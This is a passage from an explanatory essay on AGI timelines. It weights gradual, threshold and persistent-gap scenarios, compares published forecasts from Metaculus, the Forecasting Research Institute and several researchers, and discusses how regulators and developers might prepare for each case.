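A forecaster who isn't sure which case is true can weight them. The table compares someone who mostly believes the gradual case (60% gradual, 20% threshold, 20% gap) with someone who mostly believes the gap case (20% gradual, 20% threshold, 60% gap). The numbers are only illustrative, because the two gradual figures are assumptions and the gap figures leave out any delay between the new idea and AGI.

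| | Gradual | Threshold | Gap | Weights 60/20/20 | Weights 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 50% | 56% | 31% | 47% | 40% |
| No AGI by the end of 2040 | 5% | 0% | 39% | 11% | 24% |

These two people disagree about whether today's methods can ever produce AGI, yet their probabilities of AGI by 2030 differ by only seven percentage points. They differ far more about later dates. The second person's probability that AGI will not have arrived by 2040 is more than twice the first's.

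They should also expect different amounts of warning. For the first person, 30 of the 47 points come from the gradual case, so if AGI arrives by 2030, that person should put the odds at almost two to one that weaker versions came first. For the second, only 10 of the 40 points do, so that person should put the odds at three to one that weaker versions did not come first.

Adding a two-year delay between the new idea and AGI makes the chances for early dates differ more. The chances for 2030 become 45% and 32%, and the chances of waiting past 2040 become 12% and 27%. A long delay would make the early forecast depend mainly on whether LLMs are enough, so much of the practical disagreement is about how quickly a new method could scale.

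The cases also differ in how the forecast changes as years pass without AGI. Suppose 2030 ends without it. In the threshold example, the remaining range has shrunk, so the chance of AGI in the following year rises from 14% to 32%. In the gap example, the wait has lasted 13 years instead of nine, so the chance falls from 10% to 7%.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, bases much of its work on the gradual case with acceleration. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) assumed that METR's horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. After METR's report on Anthropic, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Naam thinks the group has extrapolated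 the wrong quantity. In *AI 2027*, AI can do software tasks several months long by about now, more than 100 times the length he finds in real research.

Cotra and Christiano have also become much more worried about the near future. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence, taken at face value, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that AI would cause a catastrophe within six months. Both have long argued against sudden jumps, and their new worry is compatible with that view because smooth progress can be extremely fast. Mother Jones notes that most people who fear such outcomes still expect them to be a few years away.

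In July 2026, the Metaculus community forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The gap of about four years between these two definitions of general AI is larger than many disagreements about method produce, so a forecast of "AGI" isn't much use without its definition.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, uses a demanding definition of AGI: it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave about an 80% chance, so without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived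 must be later. Lindy's law gives 2048 if two ideas as big as the transformer are missing. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the forecasters could have reached their dates in many ways, including by expecting AI to fall short in a single occupation for decades. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

LeCun clearly belongs to the persistent gap case. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026), he calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Turning that claim into a forecast requires an estimate of how long the alternative will take. Bouchard adds one and concludes that there is almost no chance of AGI by 2032. Byrnes agrees with LeCun that LLMs are not the path, but thinks AGI could arrive around 2030.

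| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | Gradual, accelerating |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None specified |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None specified |
| Byrnes | A new method that leads to superintelligence | About 2030 to 2050 | Persistent gap, then a fast rise |
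| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | None specified |
| Bouchard | Human-like learning, reliability and creativity | Under 0.1% by 2032 | Persistent gap, then a slow rise |

No one in the table relies mainly on the threshold case. It is awkward to forecast from because an honest forecast would span a wide range of years, with no single year most likely. Without such forecasts, the published ones may look more orderly than is warranted.

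### Preparing for each case

If progress is gradual, people will have intermediate systems to study, but they may have to work very quickly. If horizons double every four months, a regulation that takes two years to write will apply to systems with horizons 64 times as long as when drafting began. Rules would work better if they based requirements on what a system can do, so that they tighten automatically as systems improve. Companies also need to decide in advance which test result would make them pause, since each new model will look like a modest improvement on one that caused no disaster.

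The threshold case makes precautions during training more important. A developer would have to test checkpoints and restrict what they can access while training continues, because it would be too late to start building secure systems once a finished model showed unexpected ability. About 95% of the runs in the example would turn out not to have needed these precautions. They are easiest to justify for the largest runs, which go furthest beyond the scale of earlier ones.

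If the persistent gap case is true, there may be more time to prepare, but some of today's preparation could be aimed at the wrong systems, because work on making LLMs safe might not carry over to a method that learns differently. If Byrnes is right about computing power, governments couldn't control the method by watching large data centres, because tens of thousands of groups could afford to use it. He therefore wants researchers to work on the safety of brain-like AI now, while such systems still seem irrelevant. If his critics are right that the new method will need large computers or will build on LLMs, the existing companies will probably develop it, and rules that cover powerful systems of any design will still apply to them.
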